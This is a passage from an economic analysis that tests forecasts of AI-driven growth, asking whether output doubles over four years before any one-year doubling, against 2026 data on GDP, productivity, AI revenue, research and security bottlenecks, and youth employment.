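The formula used earlier, (1/(1 − *p*))^(1/(1 − σ)), shows how long is long enough at different elasticities σ. Suppose *p*, the machines' share of all tasks, mental and physical, rises from 20% to 100% at a steady pace, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and there are always enough machines. With another 3% a year of ordinary growth, output changes as follows in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins:

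| Years from 20% to 100% | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | fails |
| 5 | 2.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | depends on σ |
| 15 | 3.3 times | 5.1 times | 5.9 times | passes |

In a two-year transition, the one-year doubling begins almost immediately, after years of ordinary growth. The prediction would fail even if we counted the earlier rise to 20%. If σ is zero and that rise happened within the same four years, output would have grown by only about 40%.

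Five years is close to the boundary, which is about 3.7 years if σ is zero, 4.7 if it is 0.5 and 5.5 if it is 0.61. A higher σ means easier substitution, which makes the test harder to pass because extreme growth starts sooner. In the five-year case, when the one-year doubling begins, people still do 70% of tasks if σ is 0.61 but only a third if it is zero. A shortage of chips or robots would slow this growth and make the economy more likely to pass.

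A fifteen-year transition would easily give the economy time to double first. Davidson gave a gap that long only a 10–20% chance for mental work, but it is much more plausible for work as a whole, which also requires robots.

The table counts the years over which firms put AI to use, which may differ from the years AI takes to become capable. Suppose AI takes five years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. If firms are three years behind at the start and fully caught up at the end, their use of AI goes from 20% to all tasks in two years, and the economy fails the test. If AI makes the same progress in two years but firms take ten to adopt it, the economy passes.

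Robots are unlikely to take over physical work within two years, because a robot stock that doubles every year only quadruples in that time. It is more likely that software takes over mental work quickly and robots follow. Suppose software takes over half of all tasks in two years and robots take over the rest during the next ten. If σ is zero, output doubles over the first two years but not within either one, so the economy passes. If σ is 0.5, output doubles within a single year after rising by only about 44% in the previous four, so the economy fails. Both results assume that accountants and programmers can become builders and nurses within two years. If hardly any of them could, output would rise much less at first, and the result would depend mostly on how fast factories could build robots.

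## What output, revenue and work show by late 2026

World output is still growing at about its usual rate. On December 4, 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). With the IMF's 3.5% for 2025, that makes about 14% growth over the four years from 2025 to 2028, while the doubling test requires 100%. If the OECD is right about 2027 and 2028, output would have to grow 37% in both 2029 and 2030 to double between 2026 and 2030.

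American growth has been faster lately. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports an annual rate of 4.3%, which would double output in about 16 years if it continued. But quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%. The Associated Press reports that the IMF expects only 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

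US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter but was only 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is a real improvement, but it only returns productivity growth to about its average since 1947. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's own effect on national productivity is still small.

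The effect may be larger in the information sector. Productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). But a sector's effect on national growth is limited by its share of output. If an industry produces 5% of output and its productivity growth rises by 10 percentage points, national growth rises by half a point.

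The share of American business output that workers receive as pay fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. We would expect the labour share to fall if machines were taking over work, and Nordhaus had suggested watching for the corresponding rise in capital's share. But part of the record low is explained by one exceptional quarter, in which hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.8% while output per hour rose at 4.9%.

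Growth like this in 2026 is consistent with all four positions, so the figures are little help in choosing between them. Even on Christiano's hyperbolic path, growth can stay near 3% for years before it becomes extreme, and ordinary growth is what the other three positions predict at this stage. The figures are stronger evidence against particular forecasts, such as the 23% growth for 2027 that the GATE model produced before Potlogea and Ho adjusted it.

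### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Building data centres counts as output even if nobody makes good use of the AI inside them, and it has been an important source of recent American growth. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

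But much of that equipment is imported. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) explains that statisticians subtract imported chips and servers from the investment when they calculate growth. If a company installs a $100 million system and imports $80 million of it, American output rises by only $20 million. The other $80 million is output in the countries that made the parts, so it still counts towards the doubling test. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecasts especially for suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

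The boom also takes resources from other projects. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth, Fortune (2025) reports. He thinks that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of what AI contributed. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, finds that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

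An investment boom adds to growth only while investment keeps rising. If spending on data centres rises from $500 billion to $700 billion, the increase adds $200 billion to that year's output. If spending then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to the next year's growth, and any further boost has to come from people and firms using the AI.

Official estimates of that boost are small. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. In the IMF's optimistic scenario, where AI investment pays off well, world output in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报. That gain equals about ten weeks of ordinary growth. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of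 about 1.5 points a year. If the whole world gained that much, output would double in about 15 years instead of 21.

These estimates are low partly because most workplaces still make little use of AI. According to the OECD, less than 10% of people use it every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it. In June the OECD named a shortage of workers with digital skills as one barrier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OECD warns of 'scarring effects,' recession scenarios*).

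Both the sceptical economists and Yudkowsky expected slow adoption. Christiano expected it for weak AI but thought firms would adopt stronger systems faster. A sudden catch-up in adoption later would make the doubling test harder to pass.

### What AI revenue implies

AI companies' sales can multiply many times before they noticeably affect world output. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026). But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Sustained for a year, the earlier rate would multiply revenue by about 35 and the later one by about 4.7.

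In the model that adds AI output to human output, this growth factor determines whether the economy passes the doubling test. If human output grows by 3% a year, the economy passes only if AI output grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year or less, which is 34% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue is still growing faster than that. A further slowdown would bring its growth closer to Christiano's prediction, unless the yearly factor fell to two or less, in which case total output would never double within one year.

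Suppose all other AI developers together earn as much as Anthropic. At the third-quarter rate, the sector would then earn about $140 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of world output of roughly $120 trillion. If we treat revenue as AI output and let human output grow by 3% a year, the model gives these results:

| Yearly growth factor of AI revenue | Revenue per year by late 2028 | World growth in the year to late 2028 | World growth in the year to late 2030 | First one-year doubling begins | Doubling test |
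|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.6 trillion | 3.2% | 3.8% | never | undecided: doubles in the four years to 2036 |
| 3 | $1.3 trillion | 3.7% | 8.5% | late 2032 | passes narrowly |
| 5 | $3.5 trillion | 5.2% | 50% | early 2030 | fails |

The assumption about other developers affects the dates but not the result of the test. If the sector already earned twice as much as assumed, the one-year doubling would begin about eight months sooner with revenue tripling each year, and about five months sooner with revenue growing fivefold each year. Whether revenue can keep multiplying at the same rate for years matters much more. With revenue tripling each year, AI would be earning about a thousand times as much as it does now when the one-year doubling is reached.

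We could also learn little from world growth about which path we were on until quite late. In 2028, growth on the doubling and tripling paths differs by only half a percentage point, which a change in oil prices could easily hide. Fivefold growth would be easier to detect, but the one-year doubling would then begin less than two years later.

Revenue is a poor stand-in for value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. World output is the sum of value added, not of sales. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If, say, it spent $12 billion on computing from other companies, its value added was about $5 billion. The $12 billion pays for output at cloud companies and chipmakers, but adding their sales to Anthropic's would count the same computing more than once.

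Sales to businesses can also replace other spending. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and $1 million less on paralegals, AI revenue rises but the firm produces no more than before. World output grows only if the paralegals find other productive work. And some of one developer's growth may come from customers it took from another, which adds nothing to the sector's revenue.

Revenue can also understate what AI contributes. A customer who pays $1,000 for work that used to cost $10,000 saves $9,000, but only the $1,000 counts as revenue. Anthropic earns no revenue from the research that Claude does inside the company. Windows on Theory estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more a year, so revenue from a system at that level could stay flat while customers used it ten times as much.

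Even so, the rapid rise in sales is better evidence for Christiano than the growth figures. He thought AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars a year if it kept growing as fast as it was then. Tripling every year from $3 billion in 2023 would bring it to $81 billion in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone is now $68 billion, so the industry has probably kept that pace.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would suddenly produce a very profitable model before one that could end the world. Anthropic's sales are somewhat surprising on that view, but its operating loss is not. It also has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors are clearly willing to pay early, as Christiano predicted, but they would also pay early in a bubble.

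### Work that still waits for people

Scientists describe the kind of human bottleneck that the sceptical economists predicted. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours a week and put all the saved time into research, they can do about a fifth more. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

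Science can speed up even while its backlog grows. Suppose scientists in a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and now think of 20 and test ten. Their backlog grows five times as fast, although they test 25% more than before. The survey suggests that testing now limits many laboratories, but it doesn't show how much faster they are making discoveries. The scientists also estimated their own savings, which people often do badly.

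Software security has a similar problem, because fixing flaws is often slower than finding them. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also counted the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. On those numbers, only about 4% have a fix, though many of the reports may be recent.

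Microsoft's experience suggests money and staff can ease this bottleneck. The company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A small team of maintainers can't increase its output that much. AI may help here too, because Claude has already fixed some bugs while proving open-source software secure.

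People are also a bottleneck in building AI itself. Baker describes widespread reports that businesses in parts of the United States can't find enough construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. That suggests hardware is scarce too, and AI that writes software does little to relieve either shortage quickly.

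Jones and Tonetti's model and the case for a late leap both predict this pattern, in which easy progress on some tasks makes the remaining ones more important. They differ on what will happen when machines can test hypotheses, check repairs and build data centres, and the present backlogs don't show which is right. Microsoft's October total fits Christiano's view somewhat better, because output rose sharply while people were still involved.

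### Whether AI is replacing people

The OECD finds no evidence that AI has yet caused a general fall in employment, and hours worked in American business rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter. The clearest signs that AI is replacing workers are among young people in jobs it can partly do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

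The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) likewise reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total employment shows no discernible fall. Replacement might begin this way, since firms can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. In Canada, however, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), so at least some of the fall there must have another cause.

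Small effects concentrated on beginners fit a gradual path like Christiano's, but they also fit human bottlenecks lasting decades. They are evidence against large early displacement of workers, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, though that scenario could still come true in the next several years. Yudkowsky's view requires hardly any replacement of workers before the end, so these studies don't count against it.

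AI's ability to do paid work has changed much faster than employment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by evaluators. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

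If an AI system succeeds on 41% of freelance projects, someone still has to find out which ones it got right, so it can't replace 41% of freelancers. Suppose a person checks every project and redoes the failures from scratch. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, people can complete about 1.5 times as many projects as before. If it takes half as long, they would complete fewer than they would without the AI. With a 90% success rate and checks that take a tenth as long as the work, they could complete five times as many. The AI's value can therefore rise steeply even if its success rate improves steadily.

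The share of projects that the best AI failed fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a drop of about 40% in roughly a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output doubles within a year if machines take over nearly 40% of the remaining human tasks in that time and capital keeps pace. But the index measures AI's ability to do self-contained computer work, while the doubling in their model requires firms to automate tasks throughout the economy, including physical ones. AI's abilities have risen rapidly with little effect on output, as Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo expected. This also fits a late leap, and it fits Christiano's path if adoption soon speeds up. It is harder to reconcile with decades of slow automation, unless regulation or slow progress in robotics holds back the rest of the economy.

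How soon AI could do the remaining freelance work depends on how we extend the two scores. A straight line reaches 100% in about a year and a half. If AI instead keeps removing the same proportion of its remaining failures each year, going from success on half of the projects to success on 97% would take a little under six years. If the whole economy followed the straight line, output would almost certainly not double over four years before AI-driven growth took off, but on the slower curve it would have a reasonable chance of doing so.
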